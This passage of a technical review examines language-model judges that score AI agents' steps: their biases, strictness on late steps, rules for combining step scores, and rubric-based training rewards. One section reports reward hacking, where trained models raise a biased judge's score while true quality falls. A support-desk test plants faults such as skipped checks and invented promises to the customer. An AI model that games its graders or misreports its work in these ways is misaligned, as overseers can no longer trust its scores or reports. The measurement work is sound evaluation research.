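| Citation on the better answer | 59% → 65% | 67% → 31% | 66% → 41% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores for padding and citations, as the older literature would predict, but the 2026 models gave lower scores for both. A developer who still corrects for a bias toward long answers may therefore be adjusting scores in the wrong direction.

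The test probably exaggerates the large drop to 30% for emotional tone. The better answer in each pair was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite can destroy that advantage, so choosing the other answer may be reasonable. The citations were also invented, some of them implausibly, so a judge that distrusts them isn't obviously wrong. Whether a refund step is right has little to do with clarity, so tone may matter less there.

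CALM's four tones were cheerful, sad, angry and fearful. It doesn't test a confident tone, which a support agent is much more likely to use. The nearest evidence is that Brown and colleagues' false notes worked better when they sounded certain, though those notes came from a supposed reviewer, not the agent. CALM doesn't test formatting either, but Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. Elaborate writing is evidently a separate problem from length. In a test that Lukassen and colleagues also cite, the decision model Jev didn't prefer longer answers but became 8.8 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborately written.

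The familiar bias from answer order has nearly disappeared in the 2026 judges. Swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two 2024 judges, and at most 6 for the 2026 judges. For the decision models, it still changed between 8 and 24.

The rerun allows one rough comparison of whether writing out some reasoning first makes a judge more resistant. Qwen3.8-27B writes an explanation before its verdict, while two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on the same model but give no explanation first. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts.

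| Change | Qwen3.8-27B, with explanation | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, either answer | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Citation on the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 6 | 26 | 27 |

The explanation seems to be associated with resistance to a claimed majority, but not with resistance to tone or padding. Even that association is uncertain, because the decision models also differ from Qwen in their training and in the form of the request.

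A second judge would not help much with style. Emotional rewrites that changed one 2026 language model's verdict also changed another model's verdict in 81% of cases, compared with 10% for rewrites that left the first model's verdict unchanged. A mixed panel still protects against a judge that favours its own model family, but its members are likely to misjudge the same pieces of writing.

### Long steps and late steps

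CALM's judges compare two answers, whereas a step judge usually decides whether a single step is sound. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) studied this task on 594,690 steps from Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled mathematics dataset. GPT-5-mini (listed in the technical details as gpt-5.4-mini) rated each step as sound or unsound, given the earlier steps. The researchers counted a step as sound only if the human annotators had marked it correct, so a harmless step labelled neutral counted as unsound.

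By that standard 91.3% of the steps were sound, and the judge passed 83.1%. The shortfall was concentrated in two places.

| Steps | Number | Sound, by human label | Passed by the judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the solution | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| Second fifth | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
| Third fifth | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
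| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |
| Under 50 characters | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50 to 100 characters | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100 to 200 characters | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200 to 500 characters | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

The judge clearly became stricter as a solution went on. It was slightly too lenient at the start and failed about a third too many steps at the end, although the share of sound steps hardly changed.

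The evidence on length is weaker. Only about 3% of the steps were longer than 200 characters, and shorter steps showed no steady trend, so the overall correlation between length and the judge's error was just −0.03. Long steps also tend to come late, but position can't easily explain the whole 30-point shortfall. Going by the averages for each fifth, about 85% of the long steps would have to fall in the last fifth to produce it.

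Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too strict on late steps because doubts accumulate over a long chain, because it confuses the soundness of a late step with the correctness of the final answer, and because late steps are more complex. They didn't test these explanations separately. The results for steps that only restate something fit the second explanation. The judge's pass rate for these steps was 9.7 points too high in the first fifth of the chain and 43.9 points too low in the last fifth. A line such as "Thus the answer is 42" contains almost nothing to check, so a judge that fails it is probably rating the whole solution.

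Growing strictness of this kind could also partly explain why GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more of Mittal and Arike's planted faults when those faults came late in a solution.

Another model, GLM-5.2, showed the same pattern much more weakly. Its overall pass rate was only 1.4 points too low, and the correlation between its errors and the position of the step was −0.12, compared with −0.25 for GPT-5-mini. A developer therefore has to measure each judge and can't assume that it is harsher on late steps.

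### Why length can help an answer and hurt a step

A long answer can win a comparison because it covers more of what the user might want. But when a judge checks a step for errors, extra coverage earns no credit, and each additional claim is another chance for the judge to flag an error. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and these mistakes are independent, a sound step with one claim fails 5% of the time and a sound step with five claims fails 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). This would produce the shortfall on long steps even if length itself did not affect the judge's decisions.

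The two experiments also measured different things. CALM adds redundant words to an answer and leaves the rest unchanged. LUCID didn't lengthen any steps, and its long steps were long because they did more. LUCID therefore doesn't show that padding a step lowers its score, and the elaborate refund text could still score higher because of its extra words.

The apparent conflict may partly reflect differences between older and newer judges rather than between the two kinds of task, since the 2026 judges penalized padding even when comparing whole answers. A clean test would have the same judge compare answers and check steps, with the same padding added in both.

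### Strictness depends on the mix of steps

A judge is lenient if it passes too many steps and strict if it fails too many. Both problems can be pictured as a misplaced threshold, where the judge implicitly scores how sound a step is and passes it if the score is high enough. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling sound steps from faulty ones.

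The overall pass rate can be misleading. In LUCID's test set of 1,000 steps, human annotators judged 916 sound and 84 unsound. GPT-5-mini failed 162 steps, nearly twice as many as the annotators, which made it look strict. But it passed 66 of the 84 unsound steps (78.6%), and 144 of the steps it failed were sound (15.7% of all sound steps).

If the same judge, with the same two error rates, scored a set in which half the steps were faulty, it would pass 84.3% of the correct steps and 78.6% of the faulty ones. That is about 81% of all steps, when only 50% deserved to pass, so the judge would look extremely lenient. With these error rates, it passes too few steps overall when less than about 17% of them are faulty, and too many when the share is higher.

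This may partly explain why judges were lenient on AgentProcessBench, where the failed runs contain far more faulty steps. The judge's behaviour can also change with the material. GPT-5-mini passed 13.7 points too many of the early steps in which a solution checked its own work, and 30.2 points too few of the late ones. On one set of web-agent actions, it failed 89.2% of all steps even though they were correct according to the reference labels.

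A pass rate that matches the human one is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. On a version of the web-agent set balanced between right and wrong actions, GPT-5-mini's pass rate differed from the human rate by 0.4 points, but its accuracy was 50.8%, about chance.

### Telling the judge that it is too strict

LUCID's main remedy is to measure the judge's error and put the result in its prompt:

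1. **Diagnose.** Experts label a sample of steps, and a program compares their labels with the judge's ratings, overall, by type of step and by position.
2. **Decide whether to act.** The procedure continues only if the overall difference is more than two points and more than twice its standard error.
3. **Rate again.** The judge receives a short message that gives its pass rate, the true rate and the steps it treats too harshly, and then rates new steps.
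4. **Check.** If the difference hasn't shrunk on a fresh labelled sample, the developer goes back to the original ratings.

One round made a large difference on the 1,000 test steps. The table compares it with a control that corrected the pass rate without rereading any step.

| | Original | With the message | Pass rate adjusted without rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% | 84.6% |
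| Sound steps failed (of 916) | 144 | 76 | 77 |
| Unsound steps caught (of 84) | 18 | 17 | 7 |

Both corrections roughly halved the false alarms, but rereading with the message kept almost all of the true detections. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide here, because a judge that passed every step would score 91.6%. Several standard corrections ended up passing every step. This happened because 144 of the 162 steps that GPT-5-mini originally failed were sound, so the best guess about a failed step was still that it was sound.

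Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the message changes how lenient the judge is but doesn't make it better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Their evidence is a smaller set of 84 unsound and 84 sound steps, on which accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. But the published figures imply that without the message the judge had failed just 6 of those 84 sound steps, about half its usual rate, so it had little room to improve on them. Over all 1,000 steps, the average of its accuracy on sound and on unsound steps rose from 52.9% to 56.0%. There are too few unsound steps for either result to settle the question. The practical benefit is limited either way, because even with the message the judge missed 67 of the 84 unsound steps.

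Giving only the overall pass rates in the message worked as well as adding the breakdown by type and position, and different wordings gave similar results. The message reduced the shortfall in the second half of solutions from 18.4 to 8.5 points but didn't eliminate it, so late steps probably need a separate message.

The message can do harm if the judge doesn't need it. When GLM-5.2 received the one written for GPT-5-mini, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.5%, but the published scores imply that it went from slightly too strict to slightly too lenient and caught 10 of the 84 unsound steps instead of 13. On an easy set of school mathematics, the message lowered GPT-5-mini's own accuracy from 94.6% to 92.4%. Telling the judge to relax would be a poor choice for a shop that mainly wants to catch refunds made without an eligibility check.

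Showing the judge labelled examples worked less well. On another collection of mathematics problems, up to ten examples raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.0%, while the message raised it to 87.9%. Retrieving examples that resembled the step under review lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 55.0%, mostly because the design mistakenly replaced the earlier steps of the solution with the examples. Even with those steps restored, accuracy was only 69.9%.

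### Correcting the statistics

Sometimes a developer doesn't need each verdict to be right, only the totals, such as the share of sound steps or how that share varies with position. For this purpose LUCID uses an existing method called design-based supervised learning. It combines cheap ratings of every step with expert labels for a random sample. The corrected value for step i is

ỹᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + (bᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)

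Here μ̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that the step is sound, based on the judge's rating and the step's type, position and length. The prediction model is trained on labelled steps from other problems. Yᵢ is the expert's label, 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. The indicator bᵢ is 1 if an expert labelled the step and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the step was chosen for labelling.

In a hypothetical example, experts label 1,000 of 10,000 steps, so πᵢ is 0.1. The predictions average 0.86 across all steps. On the labelled steps, the experts' labels average 0.05 higher than the predictions, so the formula adds 0.05 and gives a corrected rate of 0.91. This correction works even if the predictions are poor, provided that the sample was random. If the experts had labelled only the steps that looked suspicious, and the developer had still entered 0.1 for each, the result would be wrong.

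The value for a single labelled step isn't meaningful by itself. If the prediction was 0.8 and the expert called the step sound, the formula gives 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8. The errors cancel only in an average, so the method can't correct the verdict on a particular refund.

The method helps most when human labels are scarce. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used it to estimate how a step's soundness depends on its features, and compared the results with those from the full set of human labels. With 200 labels, the method's typical error was 0.84, compared with 6.09 using the labels alone. The two errors were equal at about 1,200 labels, and at 2,875, using the labels alone gave a smaller error (0.24, compared with 0.33).

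The predicted probabilities also helped in choosing among complete solutions. Picking the solution with the highest average step score gave a correct answer on 28.9% of 7,348 problems, compared with 15.2% using the judge's raw ratings and 27.5% using human labels. A prediction built from 1,000 human labels can hardly contain more information than all the human labels, so part of the gain must come from something else. The researchers point to ties, since many solutions have the same share of passed steps and only fractional scores can separate them.

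Labels from the same problem provide less information than independent labels would, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes within a problem. Accounting for this made the standard errors three to three and a half times as large. A team with time to label 300 steps would do better to label a few steps from each of many runs than every step from ten runs.

### Instructions, plain wording and evidence

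The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. Lukassen and colleagues gave every judge in their rerun an instruction to ignore length, but padding the better answer still changed between 10 and 19 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 language models. They didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so the rerun can't show whether it reduced the effect, did nothing, or biased the judges against long answers. The prompt didn't mention tone or citations, so the results don't show whether instructions to ignore those would work.

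A more thorough idea is to have another model rewrite every step into the same plain form before the judge sees it. Neither the CALM rerun nor LUCID tested this, and it could easily remove something that matters:

| The agent wrote | A plain rewrite might say | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "The order probably qualifies" | "The order qualifies" | The agent's doubt |
| "10% of $120 is $15" | "The fee is $12" | The mistake |
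| "Refunding $108 now" | "Having checked the order, refund $108" | The missing check |

These examples are constructed, but Lukassen and colleagues warn that CALM's own rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, as one would expect if a few had damaged the content. A designer who tries rewriting should have people compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, looking hardest at numbers, expressions of doubt and claims to have checked something.

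An agent's steps often don't need rewriting. The tool call and its result already have a fixed form, so the designer can leave out the agent's commentary when a criterion doesn't depend on it. Both versions of the refund then become the same call for $108, and style can't affect the score. This doesn't work for the reply to the customer, where the judge has to assess the wording, or for written mathematics, where the reasoning is the step.

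Criteria that name their evidence should also make the judge less susceptible to a confident tone, since it has to find a specific result rather than form an impression. Lin's results with official answers suggest the same, but no experiment described here has applied the same stylistic changes under both a vague criterion and a factual one and compared the excess. The two versions of the refund example could be a simple first test.

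## Combining step scores into one result or a training reward

Even if every verdict on a step is right, the developer still has only a list of numbers. Comparing two agents or training a model usually takes one number per run. If the refund is the only step that fails, the support agent's run scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The common rules turn this list into very different results:

| Rule | Refund run | Question it answers |
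|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | What share of the steps was sound? |
| Weighted mean, with the refund counting four times as much as any other step | 0.5 | What share of the work was sound, allowing for importance? |
| Minimum | 0 | How bad was the worst step? |
| Product | 0 | How likely is it that every step was sound? |
| Position of the first error | Step 4 | How far did the agent get before it went wrong? |
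| Share of sub-goals reached | 5 of 6, or 0.83 | How much of the task did the agent accomplish? |

The minimum and the product of the step scores are always equal when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, scored as 1 or 0. They can differ when the judge gives probabilities. For example, five steps scored 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.59. The product is the probability that every step is correct only if each score is the accurate probability that its step is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct.

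The mean is a poor choice for a shop that wants to catch refunds paid without a check, because the run would also score 0.8 if the agent had made every check and then written a confusing reply. The minimum catches the missing check but is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm reduces a sound run's score to 0.

### Padding and omission

Suppose the agent makes five harmless lookups before the refund and the judge passes them all. Nine of the ten steps are now sound, so the mean rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The weighted mean rises from 0.5 to 0.69, and the first error moves from step 4 to step 9, even though the shop has still paid the refund without an eligibility check. Only the minimum, the product and the share of sub-goals stay the same. Leaving neutral steps out of the mean solves most of this problem if the judge labels them correctly.

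The product has the opposite weakness. If every step scores 0.95, a run of 5 steps gets 0.77 and a run of 20 gets 0.36, so an agent can raise its combined score by leaving steps out. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this effect with seven trained step scorers, each choosing among 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution, put the shortened version among the candidates, and checked whether the choice changed. On average, it changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores). For the Qwen-family scorer, the difference was one or two points and not statistically significant.

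Replacing the product of the step scores with their geometric mean had no clear effect on accuracy. With the Qwen scorer and unaltered solutions, both rules selected a correct answer for 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On harder problems, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. But padding a solution with steps that get perfect scores raises its geometric mean, just as it raises its ordinary mean.

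The choice of rule also depends on what a step score measures. A judge's score usually estimates whether the step is correct, but some trained scorers estimate the chance that the run will still succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends taking the product or minimum of correctness scores, but using only the last step's score when the scores estimate success, because that estimate already takes the earlier steps into account. In the refund run, the last step's score is 1, so using it alone would hide the fault.

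Other comparisons found small differences between the rules for combining step scores. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers chose the minimum because one wrong step invalidates a proof. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step's score and the product of all the scores came within about a point of each other on average. These experiments counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer, so they don't show which rule best describes the quality of the steps.

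### Criteria that presuppose other criteria

In the table above, the refund run gets credit for five of six sub-goals, including "the customer has received the authorised amount". But an amount is authorised only if the order qualifies, and the agent never confirmed that it did. If credit for the payment depends on that check, the run gets credit for four of six.

A plain weighted sum treats criteria as independent, which is how Chen and colleagues define them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting error. For example, a response can earn credit for using evidence well even though the facts it relies on are wrong. It can also lose points for lacking a medical disclaimer although it gives no medical advice.

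Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to the ones it presupposes and reduces its credit when they fail. If the judge gives criterion i a score of pᵢ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

The product runs over the criteria j that criterion i depends on. The factor λ is the share of credit for i that remains if j fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if i doesn't apply without j.

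Suppose the refund has two equally weighted criteria, eligibility (score 0) and amount (score 1), and eligibility is a strong prerequisite for the amount. A plain average gives 0.5. GEAR keeps a fifth of the credit for the amount, so the total is 0.1. A hard gate removes all of that credit, so the total is 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two small open models on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only the rule for combining scores. Replacing the plain sum with GEAR raised the models' average results from 66.4 to 72.6 and from 66.6 to 73.9. Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, at 64.0 and 64.1, probably because judges make mistakes and a hard gate turns one wrong verdict into several lost credits.

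They also measured false credit, which a criterion earns when it passes but its prerequisite fails. On average, such a criterion added 0.0922 to the total under the plain sum and 0.0032 under GEAR. A single failed prerequisite, even a strong one, always leaves at least a fifth of the credit, so this reduction must come mainly from criteria that didn't apply at all or had several failed prerequisites. GEAR also removed credit that was due: when both the criterion and its prerequisite passed, it kept only 27% of the credit based on the judge's scores, or 65% in a set of cases labelled by people.

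About half of the gain doesn't require GEAR. Writing each prerequisite into the text of its criterion and keeping the plain sum raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. For a support desk with a short rubric, rewriting the criteria is probably enough. GEAR can't represent alternatives, so a rubric that accepts either an eligibility check or a supervisor's approval has to combine them into one criterion first. The experiments scored whole responses, and using GEAR across the steps of a run remains untested.

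### Charging an error once or every time

The mean score of the refund run depends on whether the designer also marks step 5 wrong for reporting the faulty payment from step 4. The mean is 0.8 if only step 4 is marked wrong and 0.6 if both steps are, as they are under Fan and colleagues' labels. The minimum, the product and the position of the first error are the same either way.

Penalising each mistake only once is better for finding out what to fix, because the count matches the number of separate mistakes. It is also better for training, because the system told the customer the truth in step 5, and penalising that step would discourage honest reporting. A label for accumulation errors can still record step 5's link to step 4.

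Charging every affected step makes sense if the score is meant to show whether the work can be trusted at that point. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, do this with two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid, and the repair probability β is the chance that it corrects an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

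gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the first three steps are certainly sound and the fourth has a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the work is sound falls to 0.1 and stays there until the agent repairs the error. A step with a repair probability of 0.8 would raise it to 0.82 if it introduces no new error.

When Gan and colleagues removed the possibility of repair, their results fell by 0.8 to 3.3 points across four tests. All four were math tests, where replacing a wrong line fully corrects the error. But checking eligibility after a payment has been made can't undo the payment. For irreversible actions, the designer should record the repair but still count the original failure in the total.

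### Outcome and process side by side

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sorted 997 mathematics solutions by a small model according to both the answer and the steps:

| | Every step correct | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of steps were correct. These percentages are estimates because a language model with access to the reference answer judged the steps. It judged each step as if the earlier steps were correct, so it counted each error only once.

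A single combined score would hide these mismatches, so a developer should report the outcome and process scores separately. Combining them also requires choosing a weight, which can decide which agent wins. In a constructed example, agent A scores 0.90 for outcomes and 0.60 for process, and agent B scores 0.70 and 0.85. With equal weights, B wins by 0.775 to 0.75. If outcomes count for 70%, A wins by 0.81 to 0.745.

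A developer who needs a single number should finalize the process and outcome scores before combining them, and set their weights before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the outcome can influence the process score and so count twice in the total.

### Turning rubric verdicts into step rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A reward for the whole answer treats all its steps alike, so the wrong steps in a successful attempt become more likely too. Xie and colleagues' method, SRaR, gives each step its own reward:

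1. **Write the rubric.** GPT-5 solves each problem several times, compares its right and wrong solutions, and lists what separates them. An item describes a necessary piece of reasoning, a common mistake or an optional insight.
2. **Assign items to steps.** The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the whole solution and decides for each item whether it applies and which step it concerns.
3. **Add up the points.** The necessary items share 0.8 points, the insights share 1 point, and the mistakes share a penalty of 1 point. Each step receives the sum of its items.
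4. **Compare attempts.** The method subtracts the average for that step number over eight attempts and divides by the standard deviation.
5. **Add the outcome.** The method standardises the reward for the right answer separately, then adds it to the reward of every step.

For example, if a rubric has four necessary items, each is worth 0.2. Suppose four of the eight attempts earn 0.2 at step 2 and the other four earn nothing. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first four get a reward of +1 and the others get −1. If all eight earn 0.2, they all get a reward of 0 because each score equals the average.

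The comparison assumes that step 2 does similar work in every attempt, which often won't be true. Omissions are also hard to penalize, because an unmet rubric item earns no points but doesn't cause a deduction. To penalize a skipped eligibility check in a refund task, the rubric would need to list "paid without confirming eligibility" as a mistake, so that the judge could assign it to the payment step.

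On six mathematics benchmarks, SRaR averaged 72.53% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 68.96% for an earlier method that rewards whole answers using the same rubrics and judge. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 75.81% and 73.06%. The gains on four programming benchmarks were 0.2 to 1.5 points. Xie and colleagues also report that the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but these samples are small.

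Keeping the outcome and rubric rewards separate contributed little. Merging them before assigning rewards to steps lowered the average by only 0.47 points, to 72.06%, while changing the judge made a difference of about 1.5 points. Comparing attempts at each step mattered far more. Without it, the average fell to 56.76%, and the model stopped dividing its solutions into steps.

To check the judge, two of the researchers annotated 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on whether an item applied in 89.3% of cases (κ = 0.76). When the researchers and the judge both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the judge matched the researchers on both for only about 72% of items. The judge's results were very consistent across runs, so repeating its calls would not correct these errors.

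Xie and colleagues also treat the link between rubric scores and right answers as evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge credited 74.2% of the necessary items in solutions with right answers and 24.7% in the others. But its prompt included the final answer, so some of this gap may be outcome bias.

### When the reward rises and the work gets worse

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to raise them without doing better work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias. Scoring individual steps doesn't remove this problem, because each step score has its own bias.

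In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on a task where a program can calculate the true process score. A model with four billion parameters had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program calculated which facts had determined the decision. After training on a simplified check that gave too much credit, the model scored 0.940 on that check, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871. The size of the damage varied across ten replication runs, but all showed some, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors.

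Rewarding only the right decision hardly taught the model anything. In 137 of 150 training steps, all the attempts reached the right decision, so there was no difference between them to learn from. A language-model judge did no harm in this experiment, but it only identified which facts the explanation cited, and the program still did the scoring. A judge that decides whether a step is sound has more room for bias.

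Reports from ordinary training runs are less exact but show a similar pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward for good behaviour stayed near 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the process reward rose late in training while the outcome reward declined.

Xie and colleagues blame whole-answer rubric rewards for attempts in which a model keeps correcting itself without finishing. However, one model already did this in 56.8% of its attempts before any training, so the whole-answer reward didn't create the problem. The share was 48.1% after training with that reward and 26.5% after training with SRaR. The number of self-corrections per solution rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with the whole-answer reward and 14.8 with SRaR.

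Step rewards can also fail to help. Gan and colleagues trained the same model separately with each of seven step scorers, using the scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed. Rewarding right answers alone gave an average accuracy of 63.0%. The researchers' own method reached 65.4%, two others were slightly above 63.0%, and the other four were below it. With one of those four, the model scored 59.0%, slightly worse than before training.

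*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests a way to notice the problem during training. Every 20 training steps, the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar tasks. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge grades more generously, but a growing gap is a warning. The shop can also use code, without a judge, to count the refunds that have no earlier eligibility result. If the average step score rises but that count doesn't fall, the support agent is not learning to check eligibility.

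## Testing a step judge before relying on it

A program can count refunds made without an eligibility check, but developers mostly use a judge for faults that no program can recognise. To test the judge on those faults, they need correct verdicts from another source. They can have people label steps from real runs, or they can take correct runs, plant a fault in each, and see whether the judge finds it.

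Comparing a judge with human labels tests it on the faults that agents actually make, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But people label slowly, they disagree, and their labels cover only the steps they review. The annotators who checked the Counsel judges, for instance, reviewed only flagged steps, so they couldn't count the faults the judges missed.

When developers plant a fault in a correct run, they get an exact label with almost no extra work. They can also compare the faulty run with the original, which differs only in the fault and what follows from it. But because the developers choose the faults, the results show which faults a judge can catch and don't measure what share it will catch in practice.

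### Six faults at a support desk

Mohammadi built the simulated support desk to plant such faults. It has seven tools and a written procedure. Its cases fall into six scenarios, such as a full-price refund, a refund with a restocking fee, or an order that the shop has already refunded. A fixed script handles every case correctly in six steps. A second program makes one edit to the script's calls and replays them, so every tool result comes from the simulated environment. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults.

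| Fault | What changes | Does the right outcome survive? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | The agent requests the policy for a made-up product code | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | The agent refunds without checking eligibility | Only at full price | No |
| Wrong amount | The agent refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No |
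| Early stop | The agent stops before refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | The agent adds a false statement to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B as two judges. The reply judge received only the request and the final reply, while the step judge received the whole run and had to check each step against the procedure.

| Fault | Reply judge: flagged | Reply judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: paired discrimination |
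|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Wrong amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The step judge also raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, while the reply judge flagged 33 of them.

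### Paired discrimination

A judge's recall is the share of faulty runs it flags. The reply judge cannot detect skipped checks, because it reads only the reply, which is identical in the faulty run and its clean parent. Its recall on these runs is still three quarters.

Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the flags that the judge would have raised anyway:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

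For early stops, the reply judge flagged all 50 faulty runs but also 17 of the 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is 50/50 − 17/50 = 0.66. For the wrong-tool fault, it flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and the same 17 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is zero.

The reply judge's recall varied because it flagged some correct replies as faulty. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated a case because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Mohammadi's program planted skipped checks and wrong amounts only in cases with a refund due, which the judge was most likely to flag even without a fault, so its recall on these faults reflects where the program planted them.

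A judge that flags almost every run can still have high recall and a high F1 score. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instructions as the step judge, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and because three quarters of the runs were faulty, its F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply judge. Its paired discrimination, however, was −0.01. It named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct detections, so it could often locate a fault even though it couldn't tell whether a run had one. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, and another might have worked better.

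### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The reply judge and the step judge differed in what they were shown and in their instructions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations on the same runs, adding 41 clean parents so that every fault had one.

| The judge sees | Its task | False alarms on 141 clean runs | Δ, reply unchanged (200 faults) | Δ, reply changed (100 faults) |
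|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

The judge had to see the steps to catch faults that left the reply unchanged, and no instruction could make up for not seeing them. The difference between +0.69 and +1.00 comes entirely from two faults, invented arguments and wrong tools, neither of which costs the shop anything. When the judge saw all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools, though it still flagged all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount.

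The prompt told this judge to report a fault only if the reply contained a reason to. In the skipped-check runs at full price, the reply contained none, but the judge used the steps anyway. Leaving information out of a judge's input is evidently more reliable than telling the judge to disregard it.

In 75 of the runs, the planted fault was easier to spot because the reply named the correct, lower amount although the tool had paid out the full price. A real agent would rarely contradict itself like that. The mismatch can't explain the whole result, because the judge also caught all 25 skipped checks in which the amounts agreed.

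### Promises that the step judge accepted

The step judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises. Each was one of four sentences. The judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

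The judge's explanation named the invented content and accepted it in 11 of the 41 misses, according to a keyword count. A judge that checks every step may therefore still accept the final message without verifying it. The obvious remedy is to score the final message in a separate judge call, with its own criterion and the tool results as evidence, but Mohammadi didn't test that.

A majority vote over three samples was no better than a single judgement and took three times as long. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them none of the three samples had flagged the run.

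### From planted faults to real runs

In a small follow-up, Qwen2.5 14B worked through 60 support cases itself. A rule checker written in code found faults in 13 of the runs, and every fault was an early stop.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (of 13) | Other runs flagged (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 11 | 18 |
| All steps, each one checked | 6 | 4 |

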